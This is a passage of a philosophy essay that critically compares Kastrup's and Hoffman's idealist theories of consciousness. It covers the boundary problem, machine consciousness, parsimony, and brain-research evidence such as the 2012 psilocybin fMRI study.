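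Hoffman could describe Ana and Ben with a joint kernel whose states are pairs, such as Ana's red with Ben's green, which would let them see different things at once. But a trace keeps some pairs and leaves out others. It doesn't divide a pair into Ana's half and Ben's half, and an account of dissociation has to explain that division.

### Subjects by definition

Hoffman and colleagues assume that there are subjects rather than deriving them from these operations. In *Fusions of Consciousness*, they say that an agent's set of possible experiences points to an "aware subject", which is aware even when it has no particular experience. An idealist may reasonably assume this much, since every theory has to assume something. But James and Coleman were asking when several subjects make up another one. Hoffman answers that they always do, because any collection of agents satisfies the definition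 of an agent.

This would mean that James's twelve men together form a thirteenth subject, and that any three strangers in different cities form a fourth. Hoffman can accept that, since he thinks human perception reveals very little about other agents. But he can't cite the mathematics as evidence for it, because the probabilities for the twelve men together would be the same if there were only twelve minds.

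Hoffman and colleagues infer that there is ultimately one agent, because they hold that any collection of agents is itself an agent. They cite the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who thought that the world's many minds are really one. Yet they also say that agents can combine without end. Infinitely many agents form a larger infinity of combinations, those combinations form a still larger infinity, and so on. If every collection leads to a larger one, there is no final collection that could be the one agent.

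Hoffman and his co-authors prove that the trace order has no greatest member either. A kernel has only one trace on any given set of states, so two agents who see red and green with different probabilities can't both be traces of the same larger agent. Hoffman could treat Ana's red and Ben's red as different states to get around this, but in a single chain of such states Ana and Ben would again have to take turns.

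Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the smaller agents may be "nothing but projections of the One". If so, Hoffman would also have to explain how Ana can be in suspense when the One already knows the answer.

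## Which things have minds of their own

Even a complete account of how minds divide or combine wouldn't explain where one mind ends. Ana's experience doesn't include Ben's, but nothing said so far explains why it isn't confined to half of her brain, or why it doesn't include the whole kitchen. Kastrup and Hoffman disagree most clearly on this question. Kastrup puts the boundaries around living organisms, while Hoffman thinks the difference between living and non-living things is an artefact of human perception.

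### The boundary problem

What in nature marks where one subject ends and another begins? Gregg Rosenberg, whose argument about bare differences Kastrup uses against physicalism, calls this the boundary problem. Rosenberg (2012), in *Causality and the Combination Problem*, argues that it is harder than the combination problem. Nature has many rules for combining things, such as waves that meet or cells that form an organ in a foetus, so there could be one for experiences. The difficulty is making the combining stop in the right place. If experiences never combine, the world is full of tiny flickers of feeling and nobody can think. If they combine as waves do, there is one universal experience and no other subjects. Animal minds exist between these extremes, at the scale of brains.

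In *A Place for Consciousness* (2004), Rosenberg used thought experiments to show how little anyone knows about the boundaries of experiencing subjects. hypnagogue summarises several of them in *The Boundary Problem for Experiencing Subjects*. Synchronised activity across the cortex seems to accompany a person's unified experience, but some smaller part of that activity might have a subject of its own. A whole economy might be a subject too. If only sufficiently complex things are subjects, one can imagine a world where the threshold lies above brains and below economies, so that the economy has experiences and its workers have none. Rosenberg wants a boundary that exists in nature rather than one drawn for convenience.

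A physicalist in hypnagogue's discussion proposed that a subject extends as far as the parts of a brain can share information through their neurons. On this view, wiring two brains together might merge two people. The proposal is at least definite, but people also share information when they talk, so the physicalist still has to explain what kind of sharing matters and why.

One could also deny that there is a problem. A speaker at the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting, questioned whether experience has boundaries at all. Kastrup might sympathise, since he calls the separation between alters an illusion, but he needs some kind of boundary to explain why one person can't feel another's headache.

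### The edge of the body

Kastrup holds that every living organism is an alter and that no inanimate object is. He starts by arguing that inanimate objects have no real boundaries. If spark plugs are part of a car because it can't run without them, then so are fuel, air, the road its tyres grip and the gravity that holds it down. People stop the list where it is convenient, just as they choose whether to count a mug's handle as a separate thing. But nobody can choose whether Ben's headache is part of Ana's experience. Kastrup concludes that objects with arbitrary boundaries are poor candidates for subjects of experience.

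Kastrup thinks bodies are different. Ana sees the light that reaches her retinas but not the light that hits the wall behind her. She can raise her arm just by intending to, but she can't raise a chair that way. Sensation and direct control both end at the surface of her body, so he takes that surface to be what the edge of her mind looks like from outside.

Ana's body doesn't exactly match what she can feel and move. She has no feeling in her fingernails and can't move her liver at will. If an injury left her leg numb and paralysed, the leg would still be alive and part of her body. A list like the one that began with the spark plugs can also be made for Ana, because she needs food, oxygen and the bacteria in her gut.

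A robot passes the same test. Its camera registers the light that enters the lens but not the light that hits the wall, and its motors move its own arm but not the chair. Kastrup would answer that the robot neither feels nor intends anything. He may be right, but then the test can locate a subject's boundary only after someone has established that the subject exists.

### Amoebae and metabolism

Kastrup relies on behaviour and metabolism to establish which things have minds of their own. Some amoebae of the genus *Difflugia* pick up grains of sand and build symmetrical, vase-shaped shells. Plants behave in such sophisticated ways that some researchers have proposed a field called plant neurobiology. Kastrup infers that even these organisms have experiences somewhat like ours, though he doesn't think they have complicated thoughts. In Thoughtforms Life's *Bernardo Kastrup, Richard Watson and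 Mike Levin conversation 1*, he says that an amoeba doesn't deliberate or reflect on itself.

All these organisms metabolise. Kastrup points out that living things, however different they look, share DNA, protein folding, cell division and the other machinery of metabolism, which sets them apart from everything else. He concludes that metabolism is the outward mark of an alter.

Every creature known to have experiences metabolises, but every creature that has reported an experience also has a brain, so an argument from the human case could extend only to animals with nervous systems. The amoeba's shell doesn't settle the matter, because natural selection could have produced shell-building whether or not it feels like anything.

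### Von Neumann's chain

Kastrup also has an argument from physics. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann considered what happens when one quantum system measures another. If both are inanimate, they become entangled, which means that nobody can fully describe either one without the other. Each further inanimate system that interacts with them becomes entangled too, forming a von Neumann chain. Kastrup infers that the entire inanimate universe is a single chain, so it is physically arbitrary to single out a rock or a particle as a subject. Because human observers get definite results when they measure something, he follows von Neumann in leaving conscious living beings out of the chain.

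The exemption assumes what the argument is supposed to show. If observers are exempt from the chain because they are conscious, we have to know which things are conscious before we can say where the chain ends. A conscious computer would be exempt too. The evidence Kastrup cites concerns people. Nobody has shown that a fern can perform a quantum measurement, and its atoms interact with air and light just as a rock's do. Many physicists would also deny that consciousness has any special role in measurement.

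### Cells, twins and frozen embryos

Kastrup says that living things form an unambiguous category. But a subject's boundary has to be sharper than a category's, because there must be a definite answer to how many subjects there are and which experiences belong to each.

Cells are the most common hard case. A white blood cell metabolises, crawls and engulfs bacteria much as an amoeba does. A contributor to an online group about Kastrup's work reports, in *How to explain the transition of unicellular to multicellular organisms*, that Kastrup doesn't regard a cell in a human body as an alter. If so, metabolism isn't enough to make something an alter, which must also not be part of a larger organism.

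The same contributor asks what happened when free-living cells first joined to form larger organisms. Each cell had its own point of view, and afterwards there was only one, which looks much like the combination that Kastrup considers impossible. T S (2020), in *Cell consciousness in BK's model*, guesses that Kastrup would treat cells as merely nominal parts of a single organism. That might work for a human body, whose cells all descend from one fertilised egg, although the egg itself forms when two living cells fuse. It works less well for slime moulds, because the cells of some species live separately until food runs out, and then thousands of them gather into one crawling slug.

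Kastrup could say that the cells' experiences reconnect, as patients' personalities can merge in therapy, because they were always parts of one mind. But a panpsychist could then say the same about particles' experiences.

A gardener can grow a second willow by planting a branch cut from the first. The branch metabolises throughout, so metabolism doesn't show when a second subject begins, whether at the cut, when the first new root grows or at some other moment.

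A virus has genes and evolves, but it isn't an alter by Kastrup's criterion because it doesn't metabolise outside a cell. Frozen embryos are a harder case, because freezing nearly stops their metabolism and they can resume development years later. If an embryo is an alter, either that alter ends when the embryo is frozen and a new one begins when it thaws, or an alter can exist without metabolism.

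An embryo that splits into identical twins is less of a problem for Kastrup, because he already believes that minds divide. He would only have to say whether the first subject survives as one twin or is replaced by two new subjects. He can't use metabolism to decide that either, since it continues without a break in both halves.

Conjoined twins are the most direct evidence against a one-to-one match between organisms and subjects. In one form of twinning, two heads appear to share a body. *Conjoined twinning & biological individuation* argues that leading accounts of organisms, which treat an organism as an integrated whole, imply that such twins are a single human animal. Yet each twin can have thoughts that the other doesn't know about. Madden discusses this case together with surgery that cuts the connection between the two halves of the brain, because both are problems for the view that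 a person simply is an organism.

Kastrup doesn't discuss viruses, conjoined twins or splitting embryos in his 2018 article. He could say that conjoined twins are two alters within one organism, since he thinks a human mind can divide again. But then a metabolising body would show only that there is at least one subject, and counting brains would be a better way to find out how many there are.

Kastrup might also appeal to the Markov blanket, the statistical boundary between an organism and its surroundings. In *Matter from consciousness*, aurocafe notes that this boundary is logical rather than spatial, so two blankets could overlap in one body. But one can also draw a blanket around a cell, an organ or an ant colony. Kastrup would still face the boundary problem, because he would need a reason to prefer one of these blankets.

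### Hoffman's rock

Suppose Ana looks at Ben and then at a rock. According to Hoffman and colleagues, she interacts with conscious agents both times. Ben's face gives her some idea of whether he is happy, afraid or bored. The rock looks hard and brittle, and she learns almost nothing from it about anyone's experience. They attribute this difference to her perceptual interface, which leaves out most of what it represents. For the same reason, they think the distinction between living and non-living things reflects the limits of human perception. They cite a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that describes the literature on defining life as "vast, repetitive, and utterly inconclusive".

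Hoffman thinks of a rock as an icon that exists only while someone perceives it, and he isn't saying that the rock has feelings. The icon is roughly like the grey square that others see when someone on a video call switches off their camera. The square has no thoughts, though there is a person behind it.

Prentner and Hoffman (2024) are more cautious in *Interfacing consciousness*. They say that consciousness first becomes visible to people in living beings, but see no logical reason why it should be limited to them. They accept that treating agency as something only living things have may be valid "for most practical purposes".

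The difficulty of defining life only weakly supports this claim, since midday and midnight are different even though nobody can say exactly when day turns into night. The claim depends mostly on conscious realism, which assumes that the whole world consists of conscious agents and so implies that there are some behind the rock. A physicalist can say that Ana learns nothing about the rock's inner life because it doesn't have one.

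### What singles out a person

Hoffman treats the boundary between Ben and the rock as an artefact of perception, so he avoids Kastrup's hard cases, such as having to decide whether a virus is alive. But Ana still has her own experience and not Ben's, and the boundary between their experiences can't be an artefact of how someone else perceives her.

Under Hoffman's mathematical definition, any collection of agents is itself an agent, even Ana together with whatever lies behind the rock. This leaves him with too many candidates. Rosenberg wanted a criterion that would favour some groupings over others, which this definition does not provide.

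Hoffman and colleagues say that a basic agent has no self and that networks of agents must construct one. They don't yet say which networks do. The Trace Institute's list of open questions includes what makes an individual human self and why a person's experience is unified. Its draft whitepaper suggests that a self might be whatever unifies certain "experiential threads", but leaves open how to make this precise.

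Markov chains have one kind of natural division, into communicating classes, whose states can all lead to one another. These classes would not separate subjects who talk to each other. When Ana and Ben talk, her experiences can lead to his and his to hers, so a chain containing both sets of experiences would put them in the same class. Hoffman has also already assigned these classes to particles.

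### Computers and water pipes

Kastrup excludes robots and language programs from his argument about behaviour because engineers built them to simulate living things. This precaution is reasonable, because if people designed a machine to talk as though it were sad, its talk is poor evidence that it is sad, although that design doesn't show that the machine feels nothing.

Kastrup (2023) argues in *AI won't be conscious, and here is why* that brains and computers resemble each other only in an abstract description of how information flows. A brain is moist, burns chemical fuel and uses neurotransmitters, whereas a computer moves charges through silicon. He wrote the essay just after a debate with Hoffman and Susan Schneider. Schneider, who thinks computers may well become conscious, answered that birds and aeroplanes are also very different, but both fly.

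Kastrup replies that anything a computer does could in principle be done with water, pipes and valves. The plumbing in an ordinary house does the work of about five to ten transistors. If that plumbing isn't conscious, he sees no reason why adding more pipes would make it conscious, or why adding transistors or changing the software would make a computer conscious. He admits that he can't refute the claim that a computer could be conscious, but he takes it no more seriously than the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Essentia Foundation's *Computer scientists don't truly understand this* (2024) presents a later lecture in which he again calls the idea silly.

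The pipes make the hard problem vivid, but a similar argument can be made against Kastrup's own criterion. A living cell consists of ordinary chemicals, and the same chemicals in a beaker aren't an alter, so organisation has to matter for him as well. He can say that metabolism doesn't produce a subject and is only what a subject looks like from outside, but someone else could say the same about certain computations. Kastrup would have to answer that we know of subjects that metabolise and of none that run on silicon. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't justify the comparison with the Monster. On his view, making an artificial mind would require making artificial life.

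By Kastrup's account of the debate, Hoffman thought that whether computers will become conscious was the wrong question. Prentner and Hoffman think computation can't create consciousness because it is one way of describing how the activity of conscious agents appears on an interface. They think brains can't create consciousness either. In the Trace Institute's whitepaper, machines, like the rest of the physical world, are "just an interface representation of consciousness".

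Hoffman is as doubtful as Kastrup about engineering an experience. In the BBC's *'We feel it in our bones'* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to give an AI a particular experience, or even where to begin. Yet he can't dismiss the machine as Kastrup does, because in his theory there are conscious agents behind it, as there are behind the rock. Prentner and Hoffman suggest that AI could help people adjust their interface and so learn more about agents that already exist. But Hoffman has no criterion for deciding whether the agents behind a particular computer form a self.

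### Whose suffering counts

Kastrup compares AI to a nuclear power plant, which needs safety precautions but has no rights. He regards work on the ethics of how to treat AI systems as a waste of scarce resources.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, reach a similar conclusion from a revised version of his theory, which they call biological idealism. They imagine a single power socket that can support either an AI that begs not to be switched off or the incubator of a silent premature infant. They would unplug the AI because, in their view, a subject must be a living body that continually maintains itself, and the infant is one whether or not it can say what it feels. They add that society could harm people by spending limited energy and attention on machines it treats as conscious.

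Few people would choose the AI, and a physicalist can defend choosing the infant by pointing to its brain. It is harder to say whether a machine could have feelings without being alive. Bekkers and Ciaunica answer that such feelings would be so unlike ours that they would need a different word. But if a machine were in a state that was terrible to be in, using a different word for it wouldn't make it less terrible.

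Prentner and Hoffman draw no moral conclusions in *Interfacing consciousness*. For them the infant, the computer and the rock are all icons with conscious agents behind them, so the presence of agents can't be a reason to save the infant first. They would need to know which agents can suffer, and by their account the human interface shows us very little about that beyond creatures like ourselves.

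## Is idealism the simpler theory?

Kastrup and Hoffman haven't convincingly explained how minds divide or combine, and physicalists haven't convincingly explained experience. If every theory has a gap, one might choose the theory that assumes least. Kastrup thinks idealism assumes far less than its rivals.

### The parsimony argument

Kastrup calls a theory parsimonious if it needs few postulates and still accounts for all the facts. He argues as follows:

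1. Experience is the one thing that everybody knows to exist.
2. Matter outside experience is something people posit to explain their experiences. Nobody observes it directly.
3. Universal consciousness can explain everything that matter was supposed to explain, such as the shared world, the laws of nature and the match between brain activity and experience.
4. A theory shouldn't add a kind of thing that it can do without.
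5. So we should prefer idealism to physicalism.

The eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier used similar reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry quotes. Chemists believed that burning objects gave off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier argued that if they could explain all of chemistry without phlogiston, it almost certainly didn't exist. But he replaced phlogiston with oxygen, which chemists could collect and weigh. Kastrup replaces matter with mental activity outside all living creatures, which nobody can examine apart from the objects it is supposed to explain.

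In *Conflating Abstraction with Empirical Observation*, Kastrup defends the first two steps by discussing pancomputationalism, the view that the universe consists of computation with nothing doing the computing. He thinks this view is absurd because computation is an abstraction from things that compute. He says that matter is likewise an abstraction from experience, and that every step away from what people perceive makes a claim less certain. He answers the objection that illusions make perception uncertain too by saying that perception also exposes them. In one picture of a chequerboard, two squares of the same shade look very different because of their surroundings, but anyone who sees one moved next to the other can see that they match.

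He is right that people are surer of their experiences than of quarks. But what people know first needn't be fundamental. They knew about water long before they knew about hydrogen, yet water is partly made of hydrogen. Meacham doubts that people even know about their experience first. He suggests that they start with a world and realise only on reflection that they are experiencing it.

### Hoffman's four assumptions

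In *Traces of Consciousness*, Hoffman and his co-authors list four things they take for granted: experiences, choice, action and a sequence of experiences. They promise to explain the rest, including memory, attention, intelligence and the self. They say that William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher associated with the principle of parsimony, "would be proud".

Hoffman and his co-authors call an unexplained starting point a "miracle" and acknowledge that their theory needs several. They don't explain what makes experience or choice possible, what determines which experience an agent has now, or what determines how its actions affect other agents. They reply that every theory has assumptions it can't explain, and that theirs at least doesn't need a physical basis for consciousness.

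Counting only the four assumptions leaves out the probabilities needed to describe each agent. The agent in the earlier example, which saw only red or green, needed six independent probabilities. An agent with ten experiences, ten actions and ten states of the world would need 270, and the four assumptions don't determine any of them. A physicalist could claim a similarly short list, such as particles, forces, space and time, by leaving out all the numbers.

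### Kinds, things and laws

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of simplicity in theories. A theory is elegant if its basic principles are few and concise, and parsimonious if it posits few things. Parsimony can mean positing fewer kinds of thing or fewer individual things.

The philosopher David Lewis preferred theories that posit fewer kinds of things, but he was willing to accept a great many things of the same kind. He believed that countless other possible worlds are as real as this one. Scientists sometimes also prefer theories that posit fewer individual things. When energy seemed to go missing in certain radioactive decays, physicists supposed that each decay released one unseen particle, the neutrino. A million lighter particles could have carried the same energy, but nobody saw a reason to posit them.

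These aims can conflict. Astronomers once posited an unseen planet, Neptune, to explain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. This added an object to the solar system but avoided complicating the laws of motion.

The table below counts only what each theory treats as fundamental. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer recommends counting this way, so that someone who believes in atoms doesn't also have to count the objects they form. Other philosophers object that scientists don't choose theories this way.

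| | Fundamental kinds | Fundamental things | Basic laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | One | Many particles, or one universe | Physics, with an account of which physical processes are experiences |
| Panpsychism | One if everything fundamental is mental, otherwise two | Many particles | Physics, with a rule for how subjects combine |
| Kastrup | One | One | Physics, with rules for how minds dissociate and how outside thoughts become perceptions |
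| Hoffman | One | Endlessly many agents, or ultimately one | Rules for agents, from which he has yet to derive physics |

Kastrup would say physicalists believe in two kinds of thing, experience and matter. But a physicalist who thinks experience is a physical process believes in only one. Kastrup's count is correct only if no physical process could be an experience. His charge that physicalism is "inflationary" therefore depends on the hard problem.

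Kastrup claims that an experience and whatever has it are the same kind of thing. Richard Carrier, an American historian and philosopher who defends physicalism, argues that physicalists can say this too, because for them both are activity in a brain.

Kastrup's theory seems to posit fewer things than materialism. As Meacham puts it, materialists believe in one type of thing, whereas Kastrup believes in only one thing. Kastrup's physical evidence for this is that the universe seems to form a single quantum system, but a physicalist can use the same evidence to conclude that there is one fundamental physical thing, the universe.

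Kastrup's idealism leaves out matter but includes a universal consciousness, which physicalists don't posit. So the absence of matter isn't enough to show that his theory is simpler. It would be enough if physicalism posited everything idealism does and matter as well, which is how Kastrup presents it.

### Beyond the horizon

Kastrup calls "that which experiences" an indisputable fact. Meacham objects that Kastrup infers it from the existence of experiences rather than observing it. The objection is stronger against universal consciousness, since no human has experienced the thoughts that supposedly existed before life. If every step away from perception makes a claim less certain, the claim that universal consciousness exists is at least as uncertain as the claim that quarks exist.

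Kastrup accepts that he is making an inference. He says that everyone has to make at least one, except a solipsist, who believes that only their own mind exists. But he thinks his inference is more modest than the physicalist's. He compares it to inferring that the Earth continues beyond the horizon, which extends something we already know. According to Kastrup, a physicalist instead infers a "shadow" Earth, which has the same structure but is a different kind of thing.

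This is Kastrup's best reply, but the comparison makes physicalism look more extravagant than it is. When Ana looks at an apple, Kastrup and the physicalist both believe in her perception and in something that causes it. The physicalist thinks the cause is the apple, while Kastrup thinks it is mental activity. Neither believes in a duplicate, and they disagree only about whether the cause is the same kind of thing as the perception.

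Kastrup's answer has an advantage if the mental activity it proposes resembles the minds people know. But by his own account, universal consciousness is very unlike a human mind, and the more it differs, the harder it is to count as another instance of a familiar kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of parsimony depend on how one sorts things into kinds, and that a new kind of matter seems to need much stronger evidence than a new sub-species of spider. Kastrup treats universal consciousness as another instance of mind, but his critics treat it as a new kind of thing that needs the stronger evidence.

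### The same physics under another name

In Kastrup's theory the laws of nature are habits of a universal mind, but he says they are "the same patterns" as in physicalism, so he needs just as many laws. Physicists still have to measure the mass of the electron, because they can't derive it from the claim that the electron is an excitation of consciousness.

Idealism changes no calculation in physics, so critics may suspect that it only renames physics. They are partly right, but Kastrup also claims that a quantum field's activity is experience, and he points out that the theories have different implications for death. For a physicalist, a person's consciousness ends when the body dies, whereas for Kastrup only the dissociation ends. These differences don't simplify the physics.

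Kastrup could reply that physicalists must also add something. The equations describe what a field does but leave open what it is, so someone who says the field is not mental goes beyond the equations just as Kastrup does. That is fair, although a physicalist could also leave the question open.

Kastrup then needs rules that physicists don't have. The equations for a quantum field don't specify when part of it should become a separate subject, or how thoughts outside that subject should appear to it as colours and sounds. Chalmers argues that it seems possible to imagine a cosmic subject with all its experiences and no other subjects. If that is possible, the existence of Ana and Ben doesn't follow from the existence of the cosmic mind, and the theory needs something more to account for them.

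Kastrup answers that dissociation is something a mind does, and that psychiatrists have observed it. This is a good reason not to count it as another kind of thing. But it still adds laws to his theory, because he has to say when and where dissociation occurs, and metabolism gives him only a rough guide. His rivals need extra laws too, as the table shows.

Meacham goes further and says that Kastrup's theory is a form of dualism, because it holds that living things have an inner view of their own and lifeless things do not. This is too harsh, because Kastrup thinks that living and lifeless things both consist of mental activity, and a physicalist also distinguishes between them without becoming a dualist.

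### A mind that looks like physics

Chalmers raises a different difficulty for cosmic idealists, which he calls the austerity problem. If the universe is a mind whose experiences have exactly the structure physicists describe, then its states change as the equations of physics require, with little sign of thinking, reasoning or valuing. It isn't clear why a cosmic mind would be so bare, or why we should call it a mind.

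An idealist could suppose that the universal mind also has a richer mental life, which physicists don't detect. But these extra thoughts would play no direct part in making up the physical world and might have no effect on it. Chalmers calls this the excess baggage problem. It is hard to argue that a theory with such extra thoughts is simpler than physics.

Chalmers describes a version in which they would have an effect. A vastly intelligent being might imagine a universe in detail, perhaps to find out what would happen in it. Its reasons for imagining the universe would keep that universe going, and the physical world would consist of what it imagined. This gives the mind a recognisable mental life, but the known universe might be only a minor part of that life.

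Kastrup can accept the bare version, since he attributes only raw experience to the universe as a whole. He compares the universe to a brain exposed during surgery. The surgeon sees ordinary matter and no sign of the patient's love affairs and disappointments, so Kastrup argues that not looking like a mind doesn't rule out being one. He is right, but the patient can wake up and describe those experiences, which is a kind of evidence we don't have for the universe.

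Kastrup also cites a study that found structural similarities between brains and the universe at its largest scales. He admits that the two may not function alike, and elsewhere accepts that the distances are too great for the universe to integrate information as a brain does. Carrier notes that trees and coastlines also have similar branching patterns, but coastlines don't bear fruit. The structural similarity therefore gives Kastrup very little support.

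Dissociation is also harder to understand if universal consciousness has only the structure found in physics. Dissociation breaks the links by which one mental content evokes another, and Kastrup says these links depend on an implicit logic. Physicists describe no such links between parts of a field, so it's unclear what breaks when an alter forms. If universal consciousness also has associations like those in a human mind, Kastrup has to add structure that isn't found in physics, which makes his theory less simple.

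### What needs explaining

Philosophers usually prefer the simpler theory only when other things are equal. The biologist Kent Holsinger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks competing hypotheses rarely explain something equally well. Physicalists and idealists don't even agree on what needs the most explanation.

Carrier thinks idealists have to explain why the world looks physical. If mind came first, he argues, the world could have behaved like a cartoon or a dream, with no quarks and no need for brains. He thinks Kastrup has to add assumptions to get the world we observe, and that each one makes Kastrup's theory less probable. Physicalism, Carrier claims, predicts such a world without added assumptions.

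Carrier overstates this, because a physical world could also have been chaotic or lifeless, but his question about brains is a good one. A thinking creature in a physical world needs a physical organ to think with, whereas universal consciousness gives no reason to expect brains. Kastrup would answer that Carrier has ignored the most important fact, which is that experience exists at all, and that a description of particles gives no reason to expect it.

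Some invented numbers show how much this disagreement matters. Suppose someone starts with even odds between physicalism and idealism. They think a world with brains had a 90% chance of existing if physicalism is true and 10% if idealism is true, which favours physicalism by 9 to 1. They also think such a world was certain to contain experience if idealism is true but had only a 1% chance of doing so if physicalism is true, which favours idealism by 100 to 1. The combined odds are about 11 to 1 for idealism.

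A physicalist who thinks that the right brain processes simply are experiences would replace the 1% with 100%, making the odds 9 to 1 for physicalism. If both people then gave idealism a 2 to 1 bonus for being simpler, the odds would be about 22 to 1 for idealism using the 1% figure and 4.5 to 1 for physicalism using the 100% figure, so each person would still favor the same theory as before.

It is also hard to say how much simplicity should count in a theory's favor. In *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, Sober (1998) distinguishes what makes a hypothesis simpler from why simplicity should affect our beliefs and how much weight it should have. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, likewise asks what entitles philosophers to rely on simplicity. Sober thinks that when parsimony is a good guide, it is because of what people already know about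 the subject. For example, a doctor may explain three symptoms by one disease because she knows that patients rarely catch three unusual diseases at once. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how often universes consist of one kind of thing, or whether that thing is usually mental.

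## What brain research shows

Many people reject idealism because of what they know about the brain. A stroke can take away a person's speech, an anaesthetic can end awareness within a minute, and a tenth of a milligram of LSD can transform it. If the brain is only how a mind appears, it seems odd that the mind depends so closely on the brain.

### Correlation and intervention

Neuroscientists use the term "neural correlate" for the least brain activity that is enough for a particular experience. Finding one doesn't show how the activity relates to the experience. Wahbeh, Radin and colleagues (2022) point out in *What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain?* that activity accompanying an experience could be its basis, something it requires, or one of its effects. When Ana sees an apple, for example, some of her brain activity may come from paying attention beforehand and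 some from naming the apple afterwards.

Interventions are better evidence because they show what happens to experience when the brain changes. Hoffman and colleagues describe one that counts against their own theory. Area V4, at the back of the brain, is active when people see colour. If a magnetic pulse device inhibits V4 in the left half of the brain, the person sees everything on their right in black and white. The colour returns when the device is removed. Hoffman and colleagues cite no experiment for this, but strokes in this part of the brain can also remove colour from half of what a person sees.

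These effects are specific. Damage to one part of the brain takes away colour vision but spares speech, while damage to another part does the reverse. A light dose of anaesthetic makes people drowsy, and a larger one leaves them with nothing to report. A physicalist expects all of this. Neither Kastrup nor Hoffman thinks that the mind could carry on unchanged without the brain, a view that would make these findings very hard to explain.

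### Changing an appearance

Kastrup accepts that drugs and injuries affect experience, although he regards brain activity as only the appearance of experience. Changing an appearance doesn't usually change the thing itself. For example, drawing a moustache on a photograph of Ben doesn't make him grow one. If V4 were only a picture of Ana's colour experience, it would be strange that a magnet could remove the colour by acting on V4. Kastrup answers, as he does about a blow to the head, that the magnet is also an appearance, of mental activity that disturbs Ana's experience from outside. A better comparison is throwing a bucket of water over Ben, which changes how he looks because it affects him.

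Kastrup's theory is consistent with the evidence, but it explains less than it seems to. A magnet over V4 removes colour, while a magnet over another area makes a thumb twitch. A physicalist can explain V4's role by tracing signals to it from the colour receptors in the eye, and the visual pathways also explain why the left V4 serves the right half of the scene. The physicalist can't explain why any of this feels like something. Kastrup's claim that brain activity is what experience looks like explains why there should be some correlation between the two. But nothing in the idea of a universal consciousness would have led anyone to expect that seeing colour would look like activity in that particular patch of tissue, and Kastrup knows that it does only because neuroscientists found it out. He can adopt their account of the wiring, just as he adopts the equations of physics, and then he has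 as much detail as they have.

Anaesthesia is harder for Kastrup to explain. He could say that an anaesthetised patient has no experience, or that the patient has experiences but can't report or remember them. The second answer fits his view that much experience is unreportable, but it means that a patient's lack of reports or memories can never be evidence that experience stopped.

### The virtual racket

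Hoffman and colleagues answer the V4 example by comparing it to virtual-reality tennis. When a player swings a racket and the ball flies away, the racket seems to have moved the ball, but both are only images, and the computer running the game causes the movement. They think the magnet likewise only seems to affect the neurons, and that both exist only while someone perceives them.

Like a file's icon, the racket has no power of its own. Its swings have reliable results only because the program connects each one to a change in the computer. Likewise, something behind the icon of V4 must affect colour.

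Suppose a man has a stroke in his sleep. Nobody is looking at his brain, so on Hoffman's account there is no V4 to damage. The man wakes to find half his visual field grey, and a scan the next day shows damage where a neurologist would have predicted it. Whatever lies behind the icon was therefore harmed while nobody perceived it. It must also have different parts or aspects for colour and for speech, because damage to one can spare the other. Hoffman can accept this, since he has never denied that something exists behind the icons. But if he does, people can learn a good deal about how that reality is organised from the brain they perceive, which is hard to reconcile with his view that perception hides that structure.

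Hoffman and his colleagues want more funding for neuroscience so that researchers can work out what lies behind neurons. They haven't yet described the network of conscious agents that appears to us as the brain area V4, or explained why disturbing that network would remove colour rather than the taste of coffee.

### The psilocybin study of 2012

Kastrup thinks some brain research favours idealism. His main example is psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Researchers had generally assumed that psychedelic drugs make the brain more active. According to *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, a review of the field, early scans with radioactive tracers had shown increased activity in several brain areas after psilocybin or mescaline.

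Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues (2012), in *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies*, reported the opposite. They infused 2 milligrams of psilocybin into a vein over one minute in healthy volunteers who had all taken a hallucinogen before. They measured blood flow in the brain in one group of 15 and the BOLD signal, which depends on how much oxygen the blood carries, in a separate group of 15. Five minutes after the infusion, the first group rated the intensity of the effects at 6.7 out of 10 on average.

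Both measures fell in some areas and rose in none. They fell most in well-connected "hub" regions, such as the thalamus and the front and back of the cingulate cortex, which lies deep between the two halves of the brain. Blood flow at the back of the cingulate fell by up to 20% in some people. People whose blood flow fell more at the front of the cingulate tended to report stronger effects. The correlation was 0.55, so the fall in blood flow accounted for about 30% of the variation in intensity, though with only 15 people this figure is very uncertain.

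In *This is Your Brain on Drugs*, a magazine column about the study, the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that it was "utterly unclear" why this state should expand the mind. In Scientific American's *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*, Kastrup and the psychologist Edward Kelly ask how experience can become richer when brain activity goes down, if that activity is or generates experience. They prefer an older idea, that the brain works like a "reducing valve" and normally keeps most of a larger consciousness out. In Kastrup's terms, some brain activity is what dissociation looks like, and when that activity slows down, the boundary around the alter becomes porous.

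This fits awkwardly with the rest of Kastrup's theory. If brain activity is what experience looks like, a richer experience should presumably have a richer appearance. He could say that the extra experience comes from beyond the boundary and so doesn't appear in the brain. But people remember their psychedelic experiences and talk about them afterwards. Those experiences, at least, must have become part of the alter, so they should appear in its brain.

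### Blood flow and brain rhythms

Carhart-Harris and colleagues inferred brain activity from measurements of blood in the brain, which a drug can change by acting on blood vessels directly. To check whether psilocybin had done this, they asked the volunteers in the BOLD group to hold their breath, which normally widens the vessels and raises the signal. The signal rose as much with psilocybin as with placebo, so they concluded that the drug hadn't affected the vessels.

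Later work makes that conclusion less secure. Zirkel, Isaacson and colleagues (2025), in *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex*, measured neuronal activity and blood flow at the same time in awake mice. After psilocybin, the neurons responded to a picture as before, but the extra blood flow lasted longer. The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* reports that Jonah Padawer-Curry, Adam Bauer and colleagues found that another psychedelic alters the link between neuronal activity and blood flow by different amounts in different parts of the brain. These findings don't prove that the 2012 decreases were an illusion, but they do mean that a fall in blood flow after a psychedelic is poor evidence for an equal fall in neuronal activity.

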